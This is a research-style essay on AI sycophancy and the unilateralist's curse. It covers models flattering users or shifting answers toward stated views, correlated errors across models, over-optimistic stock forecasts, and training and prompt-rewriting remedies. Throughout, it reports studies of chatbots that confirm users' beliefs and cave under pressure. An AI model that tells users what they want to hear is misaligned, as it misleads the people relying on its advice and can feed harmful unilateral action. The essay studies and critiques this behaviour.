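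Conlon and Schwardmann registered their plan in advance, which makes selective reporting less likely, but their study is still a working paper and no other team appears to have repeated it. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology project on AI advice and economic decisions, described in LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, may provide a useful comparison. Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo distinguish numerical sycophancy, in which the AI moves a factual answer towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance. They plan to vary both and measure how far people's opinions shift and how good their decisions are.

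Numerical sycophancy is very close to what s stands for in the model, so the project could replace some of the guesswork about the size of s. The team was still running the experiments when LaMontagne wrote, and no results seem to have been published. If the team publishes each person's answers before and after the advice, anyone could check how the highest estimate in a group changed, as well as the average.

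## Do people who share an AI adviser come to agree, and could they agree on a mistake?

People who consult the same AI adviser probably move somewhat closer together, but nobody appears to have shown this for forecasts or estimates of risk outside experiments. They could also agree on a mistake. Leading models often give the same wrong answer to a question, and models from three companies forecast stock returns well above what investors later earned.

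### Why a few models might draw people together

If twenty governments turned from their own expert panels to chatbots, their twenty sets of errors might shrink to a handful, because a few companies build the leading models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, puts the number of major models at three to five. He suggests that even these may be less independent than they seem, because they learn from much of the same public text, share a basic design, and go through similar training on human ratings. Governments that chose different suppliers could therefore still get similar estimates.

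But people who use the same model may still get different advice. Suppose an adviser's own estimate of a step is −1, and its answer is the average of that estimate and the user's. A government that rates the step at +0.6 is told −0.2, while one that rates it at −1.4 is told −1.2. Their views were 2 points apart, and the answers they receive are still 1 point apart.

This limits what we can learn from tests of whether models agree with each other. Researchers usually ask every model the same question without mentioning any user's opinion, so they measure the advice an undecided person would get. An optimist who has already told the model about a plan may get different advice.

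### Do chatbots pull opinions towards the centre?

The best-known recent argument that people who share an AI adviser come to agree is John Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times column of 28 March 2026. He argued that social media amplifies radical voices, while AI chatbots may nudge people towards moderate and expert positions. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), he drew on the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters.

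Burn-Murdoch simulated the people in his test of chatbots. According to a critical article by James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026), he had language models play the users, gave half of them political views based on the survey data, and had them discuss political subjects with the main chatbots. He then calculated each user's new position by weighting the user's original opinion at 80% and the chatbot's reply at 20%.

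The simulation can show whether the chatbots' replies stay near the centre when users with different views talk to them. If they do, the gap between any two users shrinks by 20%. If the chatbots instead give half the weight to the user's own view, the gap shrinks by 10%. The simulation can't show that real people would move at all, because its formula always moves a user towards the chatbot's reply.

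Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% came from a study of chatbots that researchers had told to persuade people, which ordinary chatbots aren't trying to do. The figure happens to be close to the narrowing that Conlon and Schwardmann measured in real people's choices, though those choices weren't political. Rosen-Birch also says that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy. That seems only partly fair, because the simulated users had opinions that the chatbots could have flattered. Real users may be more insistent, though, and chatbots agree more with people who sound closed to disagreement.

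Experiments on political conversations give some support to the idea of moderation. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared people who defended their own side in a dialogue with an AI to people who had to argue for the opposite side. Those who defended their own side moved slightly further towards the opposite side (by 0.20 standard deviations). They also moved further than people who did a similar task without an AI. So stating a firm opinion to a chatbot doesn't always entrench it, at least when the chatbot's role is to argue.

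People can become less polarized without agreeing more about the facts. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which Americans had short conversations with chatbots that represented their own party or the opposing one. Polarization fell when the chatbot defied expectations by disagreeing with a participant from its own party or agreeing with one from the other party. Participants' feelings about the two parties and their perception of the gap between them changed, but their own opinions on the issues hardly did. Two governments could likewise come to respect each other more without changing their estimates of the danger from aerosols.

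An adviser that is moderate overall may still be extreme on the question that matters. Kaufman, Rahwan and Zaki (2025) compared 31 language models with legislators, judges and a representative sample of American voters. The models' overall political leanings looked small only because extreme views on some topics offset extreme views on others. Governments deciding on one step would get the adviser's view on that step, without its views on other topics to offset it.

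### Do different models make the same mistakes?

When two language models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer much more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, their answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

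Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two people who had never met might also choose the same one. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and used different designs. A government that switches from one leading model to another may therefore get a less independent second opinion than if it switched to a weaker model, although the weaker model would be wrong more often.

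Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and reports that those which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, which is worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

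Forecasting is closer to the judgments involved in the unilateralist's curse, because the answer can't be looked up yet. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, after the outcomes were known. He measured each forecast's error as the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it barely changed when he left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points.

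Spiro compares the 0.77 with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. But the 0.77 probably overstates how much the models share mistakes, because some of the correlation reflects how hard the questions were. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, since the same events would surprise both.

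Models also differ in how closely their forecasts match those of other models. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the forecasting company Mantic, compared five models' forecasts on 113 questions. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities to Gemini 3 Pro, while Grok 4 and a model trained specially for forecasting differed more. The researchers then tried every permitted combination of five forecasts. Excluding Grok 4 from the best combination lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where a constant guess of 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, so its value came mostly from being different. With so few questions, the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers.

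The reason for this is an identity that holds for any set of forecasts:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

If one forecaster says 60% and another says 80%, and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Their average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. The 0.01 improvement equals the average squared distance of the two forecasts from 70%. If both had said 70%, averaging their forecasts would not have reduced the error.

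Using different advisers is less clearly good when any one actor can go ahead alone. In one case of the extended model, five actors each give half the weight to a neutral adviser whose errors are as large as a typical person's. If all five use the same adviser, the chance that somebody takes the harmful step is about 24%. If each uses a different adviser and the advisers' errors are independent, the chance rises to about 34%, because it is more likely that at least one adviser is badly wrong. If the different advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.77, the chance is about 26%.

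In each of the three cases, an actor has a 7.9% chance of acting, but the cases differ in how many act together. When at least one actor favours the harmful step, an average of 1.6 of the five favour it if they share an adviser, and 1.2 if their advisers are independent. Sharing an adviser makes a mistaken action rarer but leaves fewer people to object to it. Independent advisers would be more useful if the five could pool their estimates before anyone acted.

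### Have people's forecasts converged?

There is little evidence on whether AI advice has narrowed the spread of people's forecasts. Spiro looked for some on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. He compared the community's forecast just before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023, and checked whether it had moved towards what the three models later predicted.

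The community's forecasts did move towards the models' predictions, but they also moved towards the eventual outcomes, as would those of anyone following the news. After Spiro allowed for this, the models' predictions explained an average of 2.3% of the remaining distance between the community and the models (95% interval −2.7% to 7.3%), which is compatible with either no influence or a modest one. He estimates that his test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he observed.

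He also found no change in how widely the forecasts varied between questions. But each question contributed only one community forecast, the median of many people's answers, and that median might not have changed even if the forecasters had all moved closer to each other. The data also don't show what the most optimistic forecaster on each question predicted.

The timing weakens the test further. Many of the later forecasts were made about two months after ChatGPT became available, before any of the three models in Spiro's study had come out. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had good reason not to copy them. A better test would give forecasters the same AI adviser, record each person's estimate before and after consulting it, and measure the spread of estimates on every question.

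Spiro's last comparison suggests that people and models could also share a mistake because the models learned it from people. He averaged the errors of people and of models within each of five topics, such as technology and geopolitics. Before ChatGPT, the two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.87. This is consistent with models absorbing people's existing biases from their training text, but five topics are too few to establish much, and the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

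If that is right, an adviser could confirm a user's mistake without flattery. Suppose most officials overestimate how quickly new technology will work, and a model has learned the same habit from their writing. It would reassure an optimistic minister even in answer to a neutral question, and it would give every other minister the same reassurance.

### How agreement can settle on the wrong answer

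Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model what happens when an AI system learns from people who are also learning from it. Each person starts with one independent estimate of some quantity. In every round, they replace their view with a weighted average of the views of the people they listen to. The AI's answer also changes from round to round:

a(t + 1) = ρ·a(t) + (1 − ρ)·m(t)

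Here a(t) is the AI's answer in round t, and m(t) is a weighted average of everybody's current views, which stands for the training data. A low ρ means that the AI updates quickly. Each person then blends the AI's answer with what they have heard from other people:

p(t + 1) = (1 − β)·(average of the views they listen to) + β·a(t)

where p is the person's view and β is how much they rely on the AI.

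If information can eventually pass from anyone to anyone else, everybody ends up with the same estimate. The best estimate the group could reach is the plain average of all the starting views, because each is equally informative. The group misses that average if some people's views count more than others'.

Suppose twelve governments are considering a step. Eight belong to one bloc and rate it at +0.5 on average, and four belong to another and rate it at −1.3. The plain average is −0.1, so the step looks slightly harmful. But each government is five times as likely to be in contact with a given member of its own bloc as with a given outsider. The larger bloc therefore gives 9% of its attention to the smaller one, while the smaller bloc gives 29% of its attention to the larger. Without any AI, the twelve governments would settle on +0.07, and all would think the step worth taking.

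With an AI adviser added and β and ρ both at 0.5, the formula that Acemoglu and colleagues derive gives a consensus of about −0.05 if the adviser's training data represent the two blocs in proportion to their size. That at least has the right sign. If 90% of the training weight falls on the larger bloc, perhaps because it publishes more, the consensus is +0.25. The governments agree completely in both cases, so we cannot tell from their agreement whether they are right.

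Acemoglu and colleagues show that adjusting the training data does not reliably fix this if the AI updates too quickly, because it then learns from views it has only just influenced and counts its own earlier answers as new evidence. When ρ is below a certain value, meaning that updating is too fast, practically no choice of training weights improves on having no AI across the whole range of networks and habits of use they consider. With slower updating, some choices do.

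Giving more weight to the smaller bloc can also go too far. When people rely only lightly on the AI, the extra weight helps if the blocs are moderately separate but does harm if they mix freely or hardly talk to each other. Acemoglu and colleagues get better results from several specialized AI systems, each learning about one topic from people with direct knowledge of it. In their model, these systems always improve on having no AI. For aerosols, one system might learn about rainfall from climate scientists and another about harvests from farmers.

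The AI in this model gives everyone the same answer, so convergence is partly built in. We could make it sycophantic by mixing each person's own view into the answer they receive. If people kept averaging as before, they would still converge, but usually more slowly, because their answers would have less in common. Slow convergence could matter a great deal to the curse, because an optimist can act long before the group agrees.

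### Executives, ChatGPT and Nvidia

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, Harvard Business Review, 2025) describes an experiment in which about 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the AI chipmaker Nvidia. Some then discussed their forecasts with peers, while others consulted ChatGPT. The forecasts could later be checked against the actual price.

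*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes a study in which participants began by looking at a chart of Nvidia's recent share price. The researchers chose Nvidia because its shares had risen so much. Participants who then used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate than their initial ones. Those who talked to peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

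The experiment covered one stock over one month, with a version of ChatGPT that is now well over a year old. All 300 forecasts were judged against the same price, so as a test of accuracy they are closer to one observation than to 300. Anyone who became more optimistic looked less accurate because Nvidia's price came in below what they expected. If the shares had soared, the ChatGPT users might have looked more accurate than their cautious colleagues. The change in optimism is better evidence than the change in accuracy because it doesn't depend on what the market did next.

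*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a preregistered study in which AI assistance improved people's forecasts even when researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident. The Nvidia result therefore doesn't show that AI generally makes forecasters worse.

ChatGPT's users became more optimistic either because its own forecasts were high or because it pushed managers who already liked the stock further than it pushed the doubters. Agreement alone doesn't explain the change, since the average would have stayed the same if the chatbot had only repeated each manager's forecast. Managers who talked to peers can't have simply averaged their forecasts either, because that would also have left the average unchanged. Perhaps colleagues raised doubts, or managers didn't want to look naive in front of them.

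There is good evidence that ChatGPT's own forecasts tend to be high. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o ten years of a stock's monthly returns in each of 10,000 randomly chosen cases between 1926 and 2023, and asked it to forecast the next month. The stocks had returned an average of 1.4% a month and went on to return 1.15%, but GPT-4o forecast 2.2%. Compounded over a year, its forecast comes to about 30% and the actual return to about 15%. GPT-4o hardly ever forecast a loss, which explains part of the gap.

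GPT-4o also predicted that recent trends would continue, although short-term movements in share prices tend to reverse. When Chen and colleagues had it rank stocks, it gave more weight to recent gains than to recent losses, whereas human forecasters do the opposite. A chart of Nvidia's long climb would likely lead such a model to make an optimistic forecast.

Models from different companies share this optimism. Chen and colleagues also had Claude forecast the whole market, and its answers had a correlation of 0.78 with GPT-4o's. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, Markus' Academy's summary of a talk Green gave in January 2026, covers a later version of the work with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' average forecast was about 2% a month, compared with an actual return of 1.12%. Telling them about research on over-optimism did little to reduce theirs. Newer models may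 do better.

None of these prompts mentioned what a user thought or hoped, so flattery can't have caused the high forecasts. An optimistic manager and a pessimistic one who asked the same neutral question would have received similar forecasts, both too high.

The managers' overconfidence is harder to trace to the model. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for ranges that should contain the actual return 80% of the time, and its ranges did so 76.9% of the time. According to Markus' Academy, ranges that corporate executives gave in an earlier survey contained the actual return only 36% of the time. ChatGPT may estimate its uncertainty more accurately than the people it advises, but a manager who asks for a single price and gets a long, fluent answer may never see that estimate.

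### Optimistic with everyone, or agreeable with each

An over-optimistic adviser and one that agrees with each user can both lead to a harmful step, but they change a group's estimates in different ways. Suppose five governments will each act only if they rate a step above +0.4, and none rates it that highly at first. The over-optimistic adviser rates the step at +1.4 for every government, and each government averages that rating with its own estimate. The agreeable adviser makes each government's estimate 50% stronger in the direction it already leans.

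| Government | Before advice | After the optimistic adviser | After the confirming adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | +0.1 | −1.8 |
| B | −0.8 | +0.3 | −1.2 |
| C | −0.4 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| D | 0 | +0.7 | 0 |
| E | +0.3 | +0.85 | +0.45 |
| Average | −0.42 | +0.49 | −0.63 |

After the governments consult the optimistic adviser, their estimates are closer together, and three of them are ready to act. Their average estimate is more pessimistic after they consult the confirming adviser than before, yet government E now goes ahead alone.

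If the governments pooled their estimates after taking advice and acted only on the average, they would stop E in the second case. In the first case the average is above +0.4, so they would jointly act on their shared error. To correct it, they would need information from outside the adviser, such as a record of how similar steps had turned out, or an estimate from someone whose errors were different. A second AI model's errors might be too similar to the first's to help.

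By contrast, asking for advice without revealing a view works with the confirming adviser, which then has nothing to confirm, but not with the optimistic adviser, which would still report +1.4. A developer could likewise train a model to stop flattering its users without correcting its optimistic forecasts, or the reverse.

Each participant in the Nvidia experiment made a forecast before and after taking advice, so the forecasts could help show whether ChatGPT was too optimistic or was confirming what managers already thought. If it was simply too optimistic, the managers with the lowest forecasts should have raised them most, narrowing the spread. If it was confirming their views, the lowest forecasts should have stayed low or fallen while the highest rose. The published summary reports only that the group as a whole became more optimistic, which fits the first explanation better but doesn't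 rule out some of the second.

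## Would the actor most inclined to act choose an adviser that agrees?

The actor most inclined to act would probably choose an adviser that agrees, though perhaps not deliberately. In experiments, people rate AI advisers lower for challenging them, but show little desire for more flattery than ordinary chatbots give. None of these experiments seems to have measured whether people who are keen to act want agreement more than others do.

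The optimist's choice of adviser matters far more than anyone else's. In the example with five actors, flattering one randomly chosen actor while the other four have a neutral adviser raises the chance of a harmful step from 10.9% to 23.3%. If the flattered actor is always the optimist, the chance is 57.8%, the same as if nobody had an adviser. If the other four are flattered and the optimist has the neutral adviser, the chance is only 23.8%.

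### Which advisers people prefer

Cheng and colleagues found that people rated replies endorsing their behavior as better than critical ones, trusted the endorsing adviser more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, participants chose chatbots that validated their political views over ones that challenged them. Both studies compared agreement with opposition, so their results could reflect a liking for agreement, a dislike of criticism, or both.

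In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people described a personal situation and talked briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

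Two other experiments, by Naveed and Fain and Conlon and Schwardmann, used an ordinary chatbot as the point of comparison.

| Comparison | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing or disapproving | Cheng and colleagues | Endorsing replies rated 9% to 15% higher in quality |
| Sycophantic, neutral or challenging | *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot |
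| Unmodified or frank | Naveed and Fain | Frank version 0.64 points less satisfying and 0.52 less trustworthy, on five-point scales |
| Unmodified or sycophantic | Naveed and Fain | No significant difference in satisfaction, trust or respect |
| Ordinary or more supportive | Conlon and Schwardmann | Supportive version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 less enjoyable, on five-point scales |

Most of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they compared each adviser with. People like an ordinary chatbot better than a frank one, but they don't like it more when it is made still more agreeable. The neutral chatbot in the three-way choice was less agreeable than an ordinary one, because the researchers used a second step to remove any remaining validation from its replies. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation that users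 like best, and caution that their result doesn't show a dislike of flattery as such.

The tasks differed too. Someone describing a quarrel may want sympathy, while someone calculating the tax on a bonus wants the right number. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also made a choice with consequences, though the incentive was weak because their decision to keep or change chatbots was carried out for only 1% of them. Demand for the supportive version was only 1.5 percentage points lower, a difference that could be chance. Demand was more than 5 points higher for the newer of the two underlying models than for the older one, so competence seems to have mattered more than extra support.

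Conlon and Schwardmann also let participants say which tasks they wanted to discuss with a chatbot. Participants didn't ask for advice more often in tasks where it made people's choices differ more. But they had a fixed number of chats to allocate, so they weren't choosing whether to seek advice at all. They wanted advice less often in moral tasks and in strategic ones, where the outcome depends on what other people do. The unilateralist's curse is both a moral and a strategic problem, so an optimist might not ask anyone. In the model, not asking is as bad as asking a flatterer.

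Even a modest preference for agreeable advisers could do a lot of harm if the actors who have it already favour the step. If each of the five actors had a 54.6% chance of choosing a fully agreeable adviser, regardless of their view of the step, the chance that someone acts would be 40%. If only actors who already favoured the step chose one, only 16% of actors would use one, but the chance that someone acts would be 57.8%.

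Even people who dislike flattery may tend to choose advisers that agree with them. An actor that can't check the truth will tend to judge an adviser by whether its answers look sensible, and answers look sensible when they are close to what the actor already thinks. An accurate adviser differs from a typical actor's estimate by 0.8 standard deviations on average, but from that of the most optimistic actor in a group of five by 1.16, so the optimist is more likely to dismiss it. The most pessimistic actor is just as far from the adviser and just as likely to dismiss it, but this doesn't affect the outcome because the pessimist wasn't going to act.

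People also differ in how much they like an adviser that agrees with them. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for personal advice, reports interviews and comments in which some participants complained of "pandering", while others valued the agreement, often because they had no comparable human support. A leader who has to keep a plan secret may also have few people to talk to, though that situation is very different from those in the study.

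Liking an adviser matters more if people then do what it suggests. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* found that, in a three-week study, people with the sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than people with the neutral one. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering, or had already taken, a questionable action, such as ending a friendship. The study measured only intentions, and only about private life, but these are closer to the optimist's decision than ratings of enjoyment are.

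### Getting agreement without asking for it

An optimist can get an agreeable answer from an ordinary chatbot just by explaining the plan. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) rewrote each of 40 debatable yes-or-no questions as a set of claims, ranging from a plain statement to a firm conviction. Three models gave almost no sycophantic answers to the questions and clearly sycophantic ones to the claims, a difference of 24 percentage points on the study's scale. Sycophancy rose as the user sounded more certain, and it was higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes". A question gives a model less to agree with, so some gap was almost inevitable. But people with a plan usually describe it as their own.

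Small changes in wording can make a model much more likely to agree. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal choices, from naming a cat to accepting a job, and allowed only "yes" or "no" answers. Telling a model "I've settled on" an option before asking whether it was the better choice raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

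Asking for agreement worked less well. Many newer models agreed less when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when the user asked a neutral question, but agreed more when the sentence ended in "maybe?" instead. Claude Fable 5's agreement fell by 32 points with "right?" and rose by 14 with "maybe?". Parikh doubts that the resistance to "right?" reflects good judgment, since the same models gave way to the same preference when the user simply stated it. The test can't distinguish a "no" from a refusal to choose, and one-word answers leave out the warnings a fuller reply might contain. Still, a minister who innocently rewords a question a few times could get a different answer and take it as the considered one.

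An actor's description of a situation can also reveal a leaning. Naveed and Fain gave their chatbots 1,591 personal conflicts, each told once from each side. The unmodified version cleared both parties of blame in 24.6% of the conflicts, and even the frank version in 19.4%. When users said they really liked an argument, poem or piece of mathematics, the unmodified version's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the cases where there was a difference, compared with 65.2% for the frank version.

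Custom instructions are a more deliberate choice, but users can write them without asking for flattery. A busy official might tell an assistant to be constructive, or to treat a decision as settled and help carry it out. LaMontagne notes that users now adjust sycophancy through prompts, and that some developers offer a menu of personalities. Even reasonable-sounding instructions can reduce accuracy. Naveed and Fain told their milder sycophantic version to be supportive but still allowed it to point out mistakes. Under repeated pressure from a simulated user, it ended with the right answer 44.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified version, and the people who used it didn't rate it any higher.

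### Asking several advisers

Asking several advisers is a safeguard if the actor averages their answers, but an actor that goes with the most favourable answer recreates the curse inside a single organization. The table shows how often an actor with no view of its own would conclude that a harmful step is worth taking after asking five neutral advisers. The step has a true value of −1, and each adviser's error has a standard deviation of 1. The last column uses the correlation of 0.77 that Spiro found between the forecasting errors of different language models.

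| How the actor uses five answers | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the average | 1.3% | 13% |
| Takes the most favourable | 57.8% | 32% |

With a single adviser the figure is 15.9%, so averaging five similar models is barely better than asking one. But similarity also limits what an actor can gain by searching for an adviser that agrees, because the fifth model will often give the same answer as the first four.

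Models differ more in how they respond to pressure. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) compared sixty models and found that the company behind a model accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it gave in to the user. An optimist who fails to persuade one company's model may therefore succeed with another's. The table leaves this out because all its advisers are neutral.

It is unclear how often people shop for AI advice in this way. In the experiments on preference, people either rated chatbots that researchers assigned to them or chose from a small set. A better test would let people who favour a plan consult as many models as they wanted, then record when they stopped asking.

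### Yes men, human and artificial

Canice Prendergast's economics paper *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) offers an explanation for why subordinates repeat their superiors' beliefs back to them. In its model, a superior wants the truth but can judge a subordinate's work only by comparing it with the superior's own impression. Paying for good work therefore rewards agreement, even though nobody in the model enjoys being flattered.

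In a simple version of the distortion, a minister and an official each estimate the value of a step, with independent errors of equal variance, and the official is paid more the closer the report comes to the minister's estimate. An official with no information about the minister's estimate should report honestly, because an honest estimate is also the best guess at the minister's, but one who knows the minister's estimate should repeat it. If the official has a rough hint, the best report lies between the official's own estimate and the hint, exactly halfway if the hint's error has twice the variance of each person's own error. The accuracy of the hint determines how much weight the report gives the minister's view, and s represents that weight in the model of an AI adviser.

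Prendergast's remedy has a cost. Weaker rewards for good work make subordinates more honest, but also give them less reason to find anything out.

The part about judging work by one's own beliefs applies well to AI. A developer that trains a model on users' ratings has much the same problem as the superior, and users who state a leaning give the model a hint of what they believe.

Chatbots and officials are less alike in other ways. A chatbot's habits come from training on many other people's ratings, and it has no salary or career that depends on the minister, so the minister can't make it more honest by changing how it is paid. But the minister can open a new conversation and ask the question without revealing a view, which is hard with officials who have worked in the same building for years. Officials can resign, go to the press or refuse to sign, and some will object out of a sense of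 duty.

Bias can also build up when an agreeable official consults an agreeable AI system. Suppose a minister rates a step at +0.5, and an official mentions this opinion when asking a half-agreeable system about the step. The system's own estimate is −1, a clear warning, but it answers −0.25, halfway between its estimate and the minister's. If the official then shades this halfway towards the minister's view, the briefing puts the step at +0.125, which is mild encouragement.

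### Governments, laboratories and firms

None of these experiments tested heads of government, laboratory directors or company boards deciding on a step they could take alone. The participants in the preference studies were mostly American adults recruited online, who discussed their own lives, familiar political issues or decisions worth a few dollars. The managers who forecast Nvidia's share price come closest, but the published accounts don't cover which adviser they would have picked.

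Surveys don't fill the gap. LaMontagne cites a study by the software company SAP in which 74% of senior executives said they trusted AI more than family and friends for advice. But chief executives don't usually ask family and friends for advice on a merger, and the figure doesn't show whether the executives trust AI more than their own staff.

It is unclear whether a chatbot would defer more to a powerful user. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reviews earlier studies with mixed findings. One found that a source's authority affects how easily a model is swayed, while another found that users' opinions could override a model's knowledge regardless of the expertise the users claimed.

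Unlike the participants, large organizations employ specialists who know more than the chatbot about the step in question, and they often have lawyers, auditors or rival departments with reasons to object. These safeguards should reduce the influence of any one AI answer. They help less if the specialists use the same AI system to draft their objections, or if the leader needs only one favourable report to justify going ahead.

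Unlike most organizations, an AI laboratory can modify its own adviser. It could train a model to be much franker than the ones it sells, or give it access to confidential test results that would expose a bad plan. But the people who most want to go ahead may also write the model's instructions and judge its answers.

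## What would stop an adviser from feeding an optimist's confidence, and at what cost?

Rewriting a user's claim as a neutral question before the model answers is an easy and fairly well-tested way to reduce sycophancy. Training a model to resist its users can also work, but it often makes the model reject valid corrections. Neither remedy informs an optimist that others have considered the same step and declined. That requires the adviser to bring up the unilateralist's curse unprompted, or the actors to agree on who decides.

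### Training a model to stand firm

The goal of training is to lower s, the weight the adviser's answer gives to the user's view. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that developers reward user satisfaction less when it conflicts with appropriate correction, and reward truthful disagreement instead. That would address a cause of the problem, the rewards for agreement that Shapira and colleagues describe.

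An early attempt, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), reduced how often Google's PaLM models repeated users' opinions by training them on artificial examples. The training worked best when the researchers left out claims that the model couldn't judge. A model can't judge whether to release sulfate aerosols either, so this kind of training may help least with the contested steps that give rise to the curse.

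Training against sycophancy can also make models reject users' correct suggestions. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested this by adding a valid user correction to 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. Models trained on anti-sycophancy examples accepted only 27% to 47% of the corrections. A method that trained the models' reasoning raised acceptance to 65% to 80%, and those models still resisted false suggestions well.

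Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested whether four small open models would abandon a right answer when the user suggested a wrong one and asked if they were sure, and whether they would correct a wrong answer when the user supplied evidence for the right one. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1 initially abandoned about 91% of its right answers under pressure and corrected about 80% of its wrong ones when given a reference note. Training it to stand firm lowered the first rate by 33 percentage points, but it lowered the second by 54.

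Across the four models and four datasets, this training reduced surrender in 12 of 16 combinations, but in nine of those it also reduced justified correction on at least one measure. It increased surrender on all four datasets for Qwen3, which had surrendered least before training. Training for both goals at once helped, but Ma and colleagues still found a trade-off in seven of the 16 combinations.

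Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer the user suggested 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 also rejected many correct ones. Instructions not to be sycophantic mentioned only the user, but they also made models less responsive to reliable sources.

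This matters for the curse because a stubborn adviser holds on to its mistakes and passes them on to everyone it advises. If a government has new data showing that aerosols would disrupt rainfall, an adviser that ignores the data could keep encouraging all twenty nations.

Training against one kind of sycophancy may also leave another unchanged. The same study found no consistent evidence that deferring to users on factual questions shares a mechanism with overpraising their work or validating their moral views. A model that no longer accepts a minister's false figures might still overpraise the minister's plan.

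Even if a developer makes an adviser frank, its effect on users' confidence is uncertain. People's confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the frank chatbot that Naveed and Fain tested, compared with 3.6% for the unmodified version. But it also fell in 9.7% of discussions with the most sycophantic version, and the overall difference between versions had borderline statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Average confidence rose by similar amounts with every version. The frank version's general knowledge was almost unchanged, and its clearest drawback was that people rated it 0.78 points less respectful on a five-point scale.

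### Keeping the user's view out of the question

One way to stop an adviser from agreeing with a user's opinion is to withhold the opinion. Dubois and colleagues tested this by having one model rewrite a user's statement as a question and pass only the question to a second model. "I'm convinced that early risers are healthier" might become "Are early risers healthier?" In a simpler version, a single model rewrote the statement and then answered its own question.

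Using two models cut the estimated odds of a more sycophantic score by about 81%, and using one model cut them by about 62%. Telling the model not to be sycophantic cut them by 46%, and changing "I believe" to "the user believes" cut them by only about 21%.

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) found more support for a third-person approach. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, having the model adopt a third-person perspective reduced sycophancy by up to 63.8% in debates. Those debates involved sustained pressure, while Dubois and colleagues scored single replies about hobbies, relationships and health. Their scores were also low to begin with, with a median of 1 on a scale from 0 to 15.

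A developer can build a system that rewrites the optimist's questions neutrally, so neutral wording doesn't depend on the optimist's willingness to use it. If the rewriting removed the optimist's view entirely, it would make an agreeable adviser neutral. But a second message, a stored profile or a one-sided description of the plan can reveal that view again.

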